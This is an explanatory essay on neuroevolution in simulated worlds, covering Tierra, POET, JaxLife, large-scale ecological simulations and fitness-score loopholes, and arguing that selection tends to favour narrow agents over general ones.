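# Evolving general intelligence in simulated environments, and why general solutions may come slowly

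## How agents are evolved in a simulated world

Neuroevolution is a family of methods for producing artificial neural networks by repeated mutation and selection. A program starts with a population of random networks, tests each one, and replaces the poor ones with mutated copies of the good ones. It repeats this cycle, often for hundreds of generations. The network usually controls something, such as a simulated robot, a video-game character or a dot that searches a grid for food. The network and whatever it controls make up an agent.

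Some researchers hope that agents selected in a rich enough simulated world would become generally intelligent, as animals did. But because of how the procedure works, selection tends to find narrow agents first, which do well in the world they evolved in and badly elsewhere.

### The loop

1. The program fills a population with random genomes. A genome is the inherited description of an agent. In the simplest case it is a list of numbers, one for the strength (or weight) of each connection in the network.
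2. It builds a network from each genome.
3. It runs each agent in the world. At every time step the sensors feed numbers into the network, the network's output sets the agent's action, and the simulator updates the world. One such run is an evaluation.
4. It reduces the run to a single number, the agent's fitness: food eaten, say, or distance walked.
5. It picks parents, favouring high fitness.
6. It makes offspring by mixing the genomes of two parents (recombination, or crossover) and adding small random changes (mutation). The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the program returns to step 2.

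Step 2 matters a good deal because mutation acts on the genome, while selection acts on what the program builds from it. In *Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of the field's first decades, Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997) warned that a complicated mapping between the two can substantially hinder the search.

Current experiments run this loop with modest populations and very many evaluations. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) used 150 agents and 400 generations. Each agent first learned for 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 time steps. The program then scored it over 100 further episodes and bred from the top 15. Offspring inherited their parents' starting weights, with changes, not the trained ones. A single run took 60,000 lifetimes and six billion time steps of learning. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) ran 150 genomes for 1,100 generations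 and tested each in ten trials of 100 episodes, for a total of 165 million episodes.

### Two generations by hand

A simple agent might have two smell sensors, left and right, and one output neuron. Its genome has three weights. The network multiplies the left smell by the first weight and the right smell by the second, then adds the two products and the third weight. If the total is above zero, the agent turns right. Otherwise, it turns left.

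In the invented world, the agent meets ten pieces of food, one at a time. Five lie to the right and smell strongly (sensor value 1), three lie to the right and smell faintly (0.2), and two lie to the left and smell strongly. Fitness is the number of pieces the agent turns towards. Genome A has weights 0.4, 0.6 and −0.3. For strong food on the right, its total is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the agent turns right and eats. For faint food on the right, the total is 0.12 − 0.3 = −0.18, so the agent turns left, away from the food.

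| Generation | Genome | Weights | Strong right (5) | Faint right (3) | Strong left (2) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4, 0.6, −0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | B | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | C | −0.8, −0.5, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | D | 0.5, −0.7, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A (copied) | 0.4, 0.6, −0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | E | 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | F | 0.1, 0.6, −0.3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
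| 2 | G | 0.4, −0.3, −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program keeps A and B as parents and drops C and D. It copies A unchanged, a common precaution against losing the best genome so far, and makes three offspring. E takes its first two weights from A and its third from B, and mutation raises the second weight by 0.1. F takes its first weight from B and the rest from A, and mutation lowers the first weight by 0.1. G takes its middle weight from B and the others from A, a combination that performs badly even after mutation changes the third weight by 0.1. Average fitness has risen from 2.5 to 5, and the best score from 5 to 8.

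E wins even though it ignores smell, turning right every time because all its weights are positive. F does respond to smell, at least when it is strong, but ranks below E because most of the food happens to lie to the right. In a mirror image of this world, E scores 2 and F scores 10. The mirrored world favors F, which turns left when the smell is faint, but over both worlds F still gets 17 out of 20 and E gets 10. A program that bred only from the top scorer in the first world would have lost F before anyone ran the second test.

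### Selection by score and selection by survival

In the example, the programmer defined what counts as success. This is explicit selection. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), much of the neuroevolution literature still uses it, through fixed benchmarks or contests with clear winners.

The alternative is to select agents without a score. Agents share one world, where they use energy to act, gain energy by eating, and reproduce if they can. *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* gives a typical set of rules. An agent uses energy when it tries to mate, whether or not it succeeds. If two neighbours try together, they produce a child with a mutated mixture of their genomes and a share of energy from each. The child dies if there is no free cell next to the parents. Under this implicit selection, fitness is reproductive success, which an observer can count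 afterwards but the program never uses to rank agents.

The biologist Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs, argued in 1991 that only this second kind of selection could be truly creative, because organisms could then discover ways of exploiting one another that no designer had thought of. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes his argument and adds a qualification that seems right: self-reproduction achieves little unless the world also allows new kinds of interaction to evolve. An experiment in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) gives this qualification some support. After Sharma removed the fitness function from a simulated chemical world, evolution continued, but the agents' complexity reached a firm limit and rose further only after the genome's format changed.

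Designers still influence evolution in a world without a score. In *Divergent Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016), agents compete for resources and mates under rules the designers chose. Agents lose energy for idleness and old age, and when they reproduce, they lose an amount that depends on the length of their genome. A world without a score can also reward narrow behaviour, because an agent that behaves very simply and breeds fast is a complete success under implicit selection.

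### How this differs from gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, uses a formula for the network's error to calculate how the error would change with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: new weights = w − η∇L(w), where w is the current weights, L the error, ∇L its slope with respect to the weights, and η the step size. Mutation changes the weights at random to w + σε, where ε is a list of random numbers and σ sets their size, and the only way to find out whether the change helped is to run the new network. Evolution can therefore work without a usable slope, for instance where an agent either survives or dies, but following a slope is generally better when there is one. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, compares the two on recognising handwritten digits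 with a small network. Gradient training reached 98.9% accuracy on test images, the best of four evolutionary methods reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4%.

Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution because it also learns by trial and error in a world. An agent acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded actions more likely. It usually improves one network over that network's lifetime, whereas evolution compares many networks. The reward can be zero until the last step of a game, so the same chapter slightly overstates the difference when it says that reinforcement learning needs a reward at every time step and evolution needs only the total at the end. A deeper difference is that a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the record of which action came before which reward, while a basic evolutionary algorithm discards it.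 The two methods are also easy to combine, as in the 2025 experiment on energy costs, where agents used reinforcement learning during life and evolution chose their starting weights.

A difference in testing can easily be mistaken for a difference in method, as one comparison in *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* shows. The task is to steer a two-legged walker over randomly generated ground, and a walker passes if it averages more than 300 points over 100 new trials. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged about 240 to 250. An evolved walker passed, but only when its fitness was averaged over 16 random terrains, which took sixteen times as many runs. When fitness was measured on a single terrain, the best evolved walker scored 220 to 230, worse than PPO.

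### What counts as a general solution

A general solution is an agent that does well on tasks or worlds that played no part in its selection, while a specialised solution does well only under the conditions in which it was selected. To test for generality, the experimenter sets some worlds aside before the search starts, then compares the finished agent's score there with its score in the worlds used for selection and with the score of an untrained agent. In the example above, E falls from 8 to 2.

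The condition that test seeds play no part in selection is strict. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* measured fitness on random seeds (the numbers that fix the details of each simulated episode) that agents had not encountered while learning, which is a fair test of what an agent learned in its lifetime. But the same seeds determined which agents bred in all 400 generations, so a lineage could come to fit them. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* drew new seeds every 50 generations, which makes this harder.

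How much passing the test means depends on how different the withheld worlds are, and it is worth separating three grades of generality.

*Robustness to small changes* means performing the same task when starting positions, terrain or noise vary. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) selected strongly for this robustness by running each agent in 20 randomised trials and setting its fitness to 0.9 times its worst survival score plus 0.1 times its average. About one in twenty evolutionary runs (112 of more than 2,000) produced an agent with a perfect score. These agents had shown only that they could survive variations of a single task.

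To test competence on many tasks, the withheld worlds differ in what the agent has to do. For example, it may have to avoid a predator when earlier worlds required only foraging. A fixed network might manage this if its genome encodes a broad enough range of behaviors, or a rule that happens to cover all the cases.

An agent's ability to learn new tasks is measured by how much it improves with experience, without any change to its genome, even if it fails at first. This improvement within a life is called lifetime learning. A test has to give the agent time to learn before scoring it. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, agents explored for 50 episodes, and only the next 50 counted toward fitness. Human intelligence is general mainly in this sense of being able to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess or calculus.

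Success at one grade is weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the next. For example, an agent that can walk over any hill the terrain generator produces may have no way to learn to swim.

### From finite-state machines to neuroevolution

The hope of evolving intelligence is older than most of the methods for doing it. Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, began working on it in 1960, according to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, a biography on the engineering history site ETHW. He evolved finite-state machines instead of neural networks. A finite-state machine is a table that gives, for each internal state and incoming symbol, a symbol to output and a state to move to. The machines had to predict the next symbol in a sequence because, as Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) argued in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, purposeful behaviour requires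 an ability to predict one's environment. In an example from Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1966), *Adaption of Evolutionary Programming to the Prediction of Solar Flares*, a parent machine got eight symbols out of ten wrong, a mutated offspring got six wrong, and the offspring replaced the parent. They described the search as one for the logic that would have been best had it been used in the past, which may not be the best logic for the future.

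Early experiments in evolutionary programming often produced narrow solutions. In *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, Fogel and Fogel (1986) had machines predict a repeating pattern in which each symbol had a one-in-six chance of being flipped, so no predictor could expect to be right more than 83⅓% of the time. The best of ten runs achieved about 65%. The machines grew to the limit of 25 states, fitting the noise along with the pattern. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Programming* describe an earlier experiment with sixteen signals in four groups of similar shape. Each evolved machine predicted its own signal very well, but its scores on the other fifteen did not distinguish the three that a person would have called similar.

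Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies developed independently of Fogel's work, and Bäck and colleagues note that the three communities stayed largely isolated until the early 1990s. Evolving neural networks gradually became common. *The Genesys System* supported both finite-state machines and neural networks as brains for simulated ants, which it evolved to follow a broken trail. In 2025 Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen published a textbook on neuroevolution. In announcing it, Miikkulainen (2025, *neuroevolution book*) described decades of work on building intelligent agents by population-based search, which was Fogel's original aim, and newer uses of evolution to improve deep learning, reinforcement learning and generative models.

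That aim still depends on evolving agents that are more general than ones like E, which turned right because the food was usually on the right. Which parts of the loop favour such narrow solutions, and how many evaluations and how much design effort would it take to change them?

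## What has evolved in simulated worlds, and where progress stopped

The world comes first among the parts of the loop because it determines which behaviours succeed. Researchers have been building simulated worlds for evolution since about 1990. Most of the well-known ones surprised their designers early on and then produced little that was new. Many of these designers wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms.

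### Programs that copy themselves

The world of Tierra, described in Ray's (1991) *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, is a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 machine instructions. An organism is a short program, with no body or neural network, that copies itself into free memory. The program is also its genome. Processor time stands in for energy, and memory for land. Ray wrote the first organism by hand. It was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Random bit flips served as mutations. Once memory was about 80% full, a routine named the reaper began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that had caused many errors. Ray did not score the programs, so those that copied themselves faster than they were deleted became common.

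In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A single mutation could make a program mismeasure its own length as 45 instructions, so that its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce because programs were allowed to run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites then evolved that captured the processor of any parasite running their code and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead, which drove the parasites extinct. Among the closely related programs that remained, a 61-instruction type evolved that could reproduce only beside its own kind, and 27-instruction cheats soon exploited it.

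All of this evolved from a program that could only copy itself, and it is all still about copying. The smallest organism had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. When Ray removed the advantage of being small, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another million or two executed instructions. After that, Ray saw no community settle at a clearly larger size, and two communities died out soon after their programs grew beyond that range.

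Ray argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, since instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. But in Tierra, a program gains nothing by computing anything except a copy of itself. (Avida, a later world of the same kind, pays programs for computing logic functions, which brings back an explicit score.)

### Evolved bodies, and brains that learn

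In Karl Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), the world's complexity came from its physics, which simulated gravity, friction, collisions and water resistance. The creatures were rigid blocks connected by powered joints. Each genome was a graph that described both the body and the circuits that controlled it, and one part of the graph could produce several similar limbs. Sims selected for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. The results included paddlers, snake-like swimmers and creatures that hopped or shuffled over land. In a second paper from the same year, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and some evolved to seize it while others blocked the opponent. The creatures did little beyond what they were selected for, and none could learn a new skill during its life.

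Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the same period, used no score once a population could sustain itself, and it added learning. Its agents lived on a flat plane with food and barriers, saw the scene as a row of coloured pixels, and could move, turn, eat, mate and fight. The genome set bodily traits such as size and strength. It also set how many groups of neurons the brain had, how densely they connected and how fast the connections changed. It did not set the strengths of individual connections, which started at random and changed during life by a Hebbian rule that strengthens a connection between neurons that are active together.

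Polyworld therefore had an ingredient that most of the other worlds in this section lack, but many of its successful lineages were very simple. Some agents ran constantly and ate or mated with whatever they hit. Others followed the edge of the world. In one early version, giving birth took no energy from the parents, and a lineage evolved that mostly sat still, mated and ate its children. Foraging, fleeing and following also evolved, but planning and tool use did not, and neither would have helped agents much in that world.

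### Worlds that change along with the agents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolves the problems as well as the agents, because a fixed world can run out of problems. The agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world seen from the side. Each terrain has its own genome, a short list of numbers that set stump height, gap width, step size and number, and ground roughness. Each terrain also has its own walker, controlled by a network of about 2,800 weights. An evolution strategy improves the walker by scoring 512 random perturbations of the network and shifting the weights towards those that did well.

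A run starts on flat ground and repeats three operations.

1. When a walker scores at least 200 on its terrain, that terrain may produce mutated copies. POET admits a copy only if the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the new terrain is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to terrains unlike the existing ones.
2. The evolution strategy improves every walker on its own terrain.
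3. At intervals, POET tries the walkers on one another's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of it takes over.

The terrains became far too hard for a direct search to solve. Wang and colleagues ran the same evolution strategy from scratch on three of them, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, and a terrain counts as solved at 230. Because a fall costs 100 points, the walkers had learned to step forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle. Gradually raising the difficulty towards a chosen terrain often worked for the easier targets but failed for the harder ones.

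Much of POET's success depended on transfers between terrains. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move on its knees. POET copied it to a terrain with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and over several hundred iterations the copy learned to stand up and jump. It then replaced the kneeling walker on the flat ground and eventually scored 349 there, against 309 for the kneeling gait with the same amount of computation. The gait learned among the stumps was a stepping stone, an intermediate design from which a small change leads to a better one. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest class.

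POET produces specialised solutions, one for each terrain, and doesn't require any single walker to handle them all. A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. With 20 active terrains, 512 perturbations and 25,200 iterations, that is up to 258 million evaluations, not counting the transfer tests. Each terrain was encoded as a list of numbers that could describe only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020) replaced the list with a small network that draws the ground, which allows far more intricate landscapes, although the task was still to walk across them. The original algorithm stopped adding new solved terrains after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version kept adding them.

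Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *JaxLife*, tried to provide variety through tools. They considered accumulated culture the main source of human intelligence, so they left out realistic physics and gave their agents land to farm, messages to send and robots to program. Children inherited their parent's network weights with random changes, and survival was the only selection criterion. An agent's weights stayed fixed during its life, but its network had a memory, so it could respond differently when it met the same situation again.

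Lu and colleagues proved that a row of robots in this world can be programmed by hand to carry out any computation, if the world is large enough. The evolved agents did not build such a computer. In runs of 65,536 time steps with 128 agents, they enriched diagonal stripes of land and travelled along them, and the robots moved along the same stripes and added to the yield. Later the stripes collapsed and energy use fell. With 256 agents, energy use rose and crashed repeatedly as the main source of food ran out.

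Lu and colleagues describe these results as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication. The evidence for communication is the weakest. It is only that the agents' actions became more sensitive to incoming messages, which would also happen if meaningless messages disturbed them more. With 256 agents, that sensitivity stayed near zero.

### What a larger world adds

One possible explanation for such results is that the worlds were too small. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, tested this with populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Each agent had its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. Agents received no reward, but one that gathered enough resources could produce a child with a mutated copy of its weights. Most runs lasted 2 million steps unless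 the population died out first, and the largest took 10 to 14 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water and energy. Agents' bodies are made of biomass, and the total amount of biomass never changes. It stays where it lies until an agent eats it, and returns to the ground when the agent dies. Energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass.

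Under these rules, on a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents that wandered inland usually failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on dry land. In a typical run without compasses on a 256 by 256 grid, nearly all the biomass had moved ashore after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at around step 185,000. Agents with a compass could evolve to walk inland, eat and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and they counted it as present when the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran four populations in each condition.

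| Grid | Founders | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

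Four runs is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues also analysed 192 runs on two of the grid sizes. Populations on the 128 grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512 grid, where mining arose about six times as fast. The compass cut the extinction rate by a factor of about 33 and raised the rate at which mining appeared by a factor of about 35.

The shape of the land also affected whether mining evolved. On the 512 grid, it evolved in all four populations with compasses on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two around a lake and three along a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that an agent on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while the other two maps have no rule that simple. If so, mining evolved most often where a fixed reflex was enough to find water.

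Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world is more than many small ones added together. They compared 4 runs on the 512 grid with 16 on the 256 grid and 64 on the 128 grid, so that each set had the same total area and number of founders. Mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but only unreliably in the smallest. They conclude that scale changes the ecology instead of just averaging out chance. The results could also have a simpler explanation. A 512 grid has the area of sixteen 128 grids, so it allows more attempts, and if agents in one region discover mining, their descendants can spread to the others. If each region had a one-in-four chance of discovering mining, at least one of sixteen would succeed 99% of the time.

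A second experiment tested vision in an all-water world where agents could kill one another. Some agents could see the 7-by-7 patch of cells around them, and others were blind.

| Grid | Average population, sighted | Average population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
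| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Sighted agents moved less and ate more. On the 512 grid they spent 53% of their actions eating, against 40% for blind agents, and they attacked about a third as often. The sighted runs on the largest grid stopped at 1.7 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues stress that the advantage of sight grows with the size of the world, and the table shows that this is mainly because blind agents did worse in larger worlds. Sighted agents killed only slightly less reliably there, and their numbers per cell fell a little. High kill rates among blind agents are hard to interpret, because blind agents sometimes crowded together and one attack could then hit several of them.

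None of these agents had any memory. The network mapped what an agent currently sensed, including its own age and reserves, to probabilities for each action, and its weights stayed fixed during the agent's life. The study shows that scale makes simple inherited behaviours more dependable, but it cannot show whether a large world favours lifetime learning, because the agents could not learn.

### Evolving eyes for one task at a time

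Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, took the opposite approach, with small populations and closely controlled tasks. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in December, from a team mainly at MIT, with co-authors at Lund and Rice universities. The team set an explicit training reward and fitness score, although Lund University announced the work as a case of digital animals that developed vision without any instructions. The team did not specify what the eyes should look like, but in the task of telling food from poison, for example, an agent gained 10 fitness points for reaching food and lost 10 for reaching poison, and its score also depended on its distance from the food.

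The genome described the number, position and field of view of the eyes, how many light receptors each had, and the pupil and lens. It contained no connection weights, so each new agent started with an untrained network and learned its task by reinforcement learning, for up to a million steps, before the program measured its fitness. Populations had 16 agents, and most experiments ran for 50 to 100 generations. Tiwary and colleagues repeated the evolutionary runs from five different random starting points.

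Agents that had to race through a maze evolved seven simple eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. Agents that had to tell food from poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. In another experiment, pupils first shrank almost to pinholes, which sharpened the image but made it dark. When the genome allowed lenses, the pupils widened again, and over tens of generations irregular shapes became working lenses.

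Tiwary and colleagues varied the size of the brains' neural networks by hand, rather than letting the brains evolve alongside the eyes, and found that larger networks improved performance only if the eyes were sharp enough to supply them with detail. The study is strong evidence about vision, since each task repeatedly led to the same kind of eye. For general intelligence, it is another example of specialisation, because each population faced a single task and evolved the equipment for it.

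### Why progress stops

The usual explanations for stagnation are too few niches, too few rewarded skills, populations that are too small, and extinction.

A niche is a way of surviving and reproducing, and when there is only one, the best competitor tends to displace the rest. Ray started a Tierra community with 20 sizes of host program and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, 8 sizes were left. When he added one parasite at the start, 16 were left, including the parasite, presumably because it kept some hosts from taking over. So organisms can create niches for one another, but every niche in Tierra was a way of getting copied. POET creates niches by mutating terrain, but even it stalled when its terrain genome could describe only a few kinds of obstacle.

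The shortage of rewarded skills is probably the deepest of these problems, because Tierra and JaxLife both allow unlimited computation, yet little evolved in either. In most JaxLife runs, agents soon began eating almost constantly. In the Bejjani experiments, widening an agent's view from 7 by 7 cells to 9 by 9 left the average population at about 16,700. Nearly everything useful to see lay within three cells, at least for an agent that could not remember what it saw. A world can make a skill possible without rewarding it, and selection favors only skills that are rewarded. Human evolution gives some evidence about how rare better worlds are.

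Population size depends partly on the world. On the 256 grid, Bejjani and colleagues started runs with 128 to 8,192 founders. The populations converged on similar sizes within 50,000 steps, and the number of founders made no clear difference to mining. Starting with more food (biomass on half of the cells instead of a sixteenth) raised the average peak population from about 1,600 to about 5,400, and made mining more reliable and extinction rarer. Larger worlds also compensated for poorly chosen network sizes. On the 256 grid, every population with the smallest networks (about 8,000 parameters) died out, as did half of those with the largest (about 78,000), but on the 512 grid both kinds mined consistently. Larger populations search faster through the behaviours that a world rewards, but the world still rewards the same behaviours.

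Extinction destroys every stepping stone in the world at once. The beach populations died out because their own dead had carried the biomass out of reach. Ray suspected that two communities in Tierra died out because their genomes had grown too long for the mutation rate, and the arithmetic supports this. At one copying error per 1,000 instructions, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly about 92% of the time, but a 1,400-instruction program does so only about 25% of the time. Most of the longer program's offspring are therefore mutants, many of them sterile.

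### When competition raises the difficulty and when it cycles

Rival lineages can supply some of the variety that a designer leaves out. In coevolution, each lineage's fitness depends on others that are also evolving, so an improvement in one lowers the fitness of its rival. In Tierra, parasites evolved, then resistant hosts, then improved parasites. This short arms race stopped when hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites.

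An arms race can also cycle. Suppose prey can hide in burrows, trees or grass. Predators evolve to search burrows, so the prey shift to trees. The predators follow, the prey shift to grass, and when the predators start searching grass, burrows are safe again. Each generation does better than its parents against the current opponents, yet after 300 generations neither side is more capable than at the start. A predator that could search all three places would break the cycle, but it first has to compete with specialists that search only the right one. An experimenter can detect cycling by saving agents from earlier generations and testing the newest agents against their opponents' ancestors. If the newest lose to some of them, part of the apparent progress was circular.

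Host and parasite populations can rise and fall in cycles without evolving. With mutation switched off in Tierra, parasites multiplied until hosts became scarce. The parasites then died off because too few were close enough to a host to use its copying code, and the hosts recovered.

Wang and colleagues object more broadly that coevolution around a fixed task, such as pushing an opponent off a pedestal, will never produce an agent that writes poetry or invents mathematics. This is convincing for simple contests like that one, but less so for contests where opponents can bargain, deceive and form alliances, because such opponents keep changing the environment that each agent must adapt to. None of the worlds described above gave agents much room to interact in these ways.

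POET builds on minimal criterion coevolution, an earlier method that avoids the arms race. That method evolves mazes alongside agents that solve them. A maze may reproduce if at least one agent can solve it, and an agent may reproduce if it can solve at least one maze. Both populations gradually become more complex, but nothing pushes an agent to get better at a maze it has already solved, and the method discards mazes that are only slightly too hard for the current agents. POET keeps such problems if they look solvable with more training.

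### Measuring open-endedness

Whether a simulated world is still producing anything new depends on what the observer counts. Ray counted genome sizes, and one Tierra run of 2.56 billion instructions generated 1,180 different sizes. A new size is easy to detect, but the genome may be an old program with padding.

In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a more careful measure called activity statistics. It tracks how long new components, such as genes, persist, and compares this with what would happen if selection were random. A system passes if it keeps producing components that last longer than they would by chance, without levelling off. Lu and colleagues write that a world named Geb was the first reported to pass, and that it is relatively simple. The test measures whether new components last, so a long series of minor ones can satisfy it.

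*Enhanced POET* counts the novel environments that the system has both created and solved, a measure called ANNECS. This excludes terrain that is new but impossible. However, the count cannot reflect skills that no terrain the system can generate would require, and it rises by one whether the solver is a general walker or a specialist.

Lu and colleagues used energy consumption as a measure, reasoning that advanced civilisations command more energy. But in JaxLife the highest peaks came shortly before the food ran out, so consumption can rise with either skill or overuse. The 10% threshold for mining is also a problem, because under it very different amounts of clearing count equally as mining. In the 1,024 worlds with compasses, the agents cleared 11% to 16% of the biomass on land, while in the two 64 worlds where mining appeared, they cleared 78% and 85%.

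None of these measures tests an agent outside the world that selected it, though POET's transfers come closest. Its three main runs made about 19,000 replacement attempts each, and about half succeeded. But each attempt tried all the other active walkers on one terrain and kept the best, so a success shows only that some walker in the collection could do better there than the resident, not how well any one walker would do across all the terrains.

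## Designing a fitness score that rewards general behaviour

A fitness score measures an agent only in the worlds where the program ran it, so an agent that fits accidental features of those worlds can score as well as one that would cope anywhere. Agent E, which always turned right, beat agent F in this way. A designer who wants general agents therefore needs a score that ranks them above agents like E and also rewards the intermediate designs that lead to them, long before any general agent exists.

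### Agents that fit the accidents of a simulator

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose experiments surprised them. Several concern Karl Sims's block creatures. When Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten seconds, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some with a somersault, which prolonged the movement. In water, creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, because the simulator's approximate arithmetic built up errors at high speed that pushed them forward. Creatures selected for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Proper swimming and walking evolved after Sims fixed the faults.

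In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Because the fitness score penalised stress on the aircraft and the pilot, zero force earned a perfect score.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learn during life which objects are food and which are poison. They reassigned the objects at random each generation so that no genome could encode the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The program had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could do well without learning to tell them apart, by treating each object as the opposite of the last. They solved the problem by shuffling the order.

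Charles Ofria had more trouble when he tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test used the same inputs every time, and organisms evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. He eventually had to track copying rates along whole lineages. His experience shows why a test of generality must play no part in selection.

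These anecdotes were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues do think that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers intend to select for and what they actually select for. In these cases the researchers fixed the problem, but only after noticing something odd. Researchers could easily mistake a less obvious exploit than falling over for success.

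### Waiting for several mutations at once

A score without loopholes can still fail if it gives no credit for partial solutions. Suppose that a skill needs k specific mutations, that each occurs with probability u per birth, and that any smaller set is useless and disappears at once. All k must then occur in the same offspring, which happens with probability u^k. A population of N agents has N births per generation, so the average wait is about 1/(N u^k) generations.

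If each mutation raises fitness by itself, the population can acquire them one at a time. Each takes about 1/(N u) generations to appear, so all k take about k/(N u) generations, plus the time each one needs to spread through the population.

Avida, the world of self-copying programs that rewards logic functions, provides realistic values for N and u. In the experiment described below, N was 3,600. Each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of being miscopied, and an error replaced it with one of the 25 other instructions at random, so u was 0.0001.

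| Mutations needed (k) | All at once (generations) | One at a time, each rewarded (generations, without spreading) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 28,000 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 280 million | 8.3 |
| 5 | 28 million billion | 14 |

The time each mutation takes to spread adds a good deal to the waits in the last column. A mutant that leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals needs about 12 generations to grow from one copy to 3,600, so five rewarded steps would take roughly 75 generations. In the middle column, each further mutation multiplies the wait by 10,000, so a population 10,000 times as large would make up for only one more unrewarded mutation.

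The formula describes a worst case. If partial combinations are harmless, their carriers survive and can pick up the remaining mutations later, which can shorten the wait by many orders of magnitude. The wait is also shorter if many different combinations produce the same skill. However, rewarded steps take longer than the table suggests, because useful mutations often die out by chance while they are still rare. Experiments are needed to measure how much intermediate rewards matter in practice.

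### Rewarding simpler functions in Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran that experiment in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. A run lasted about 15,900 generations, measured by the ancestor's copying speed. Organisms ran faster if they computed logic functions on 32-bit strings. The two simplest functions each doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

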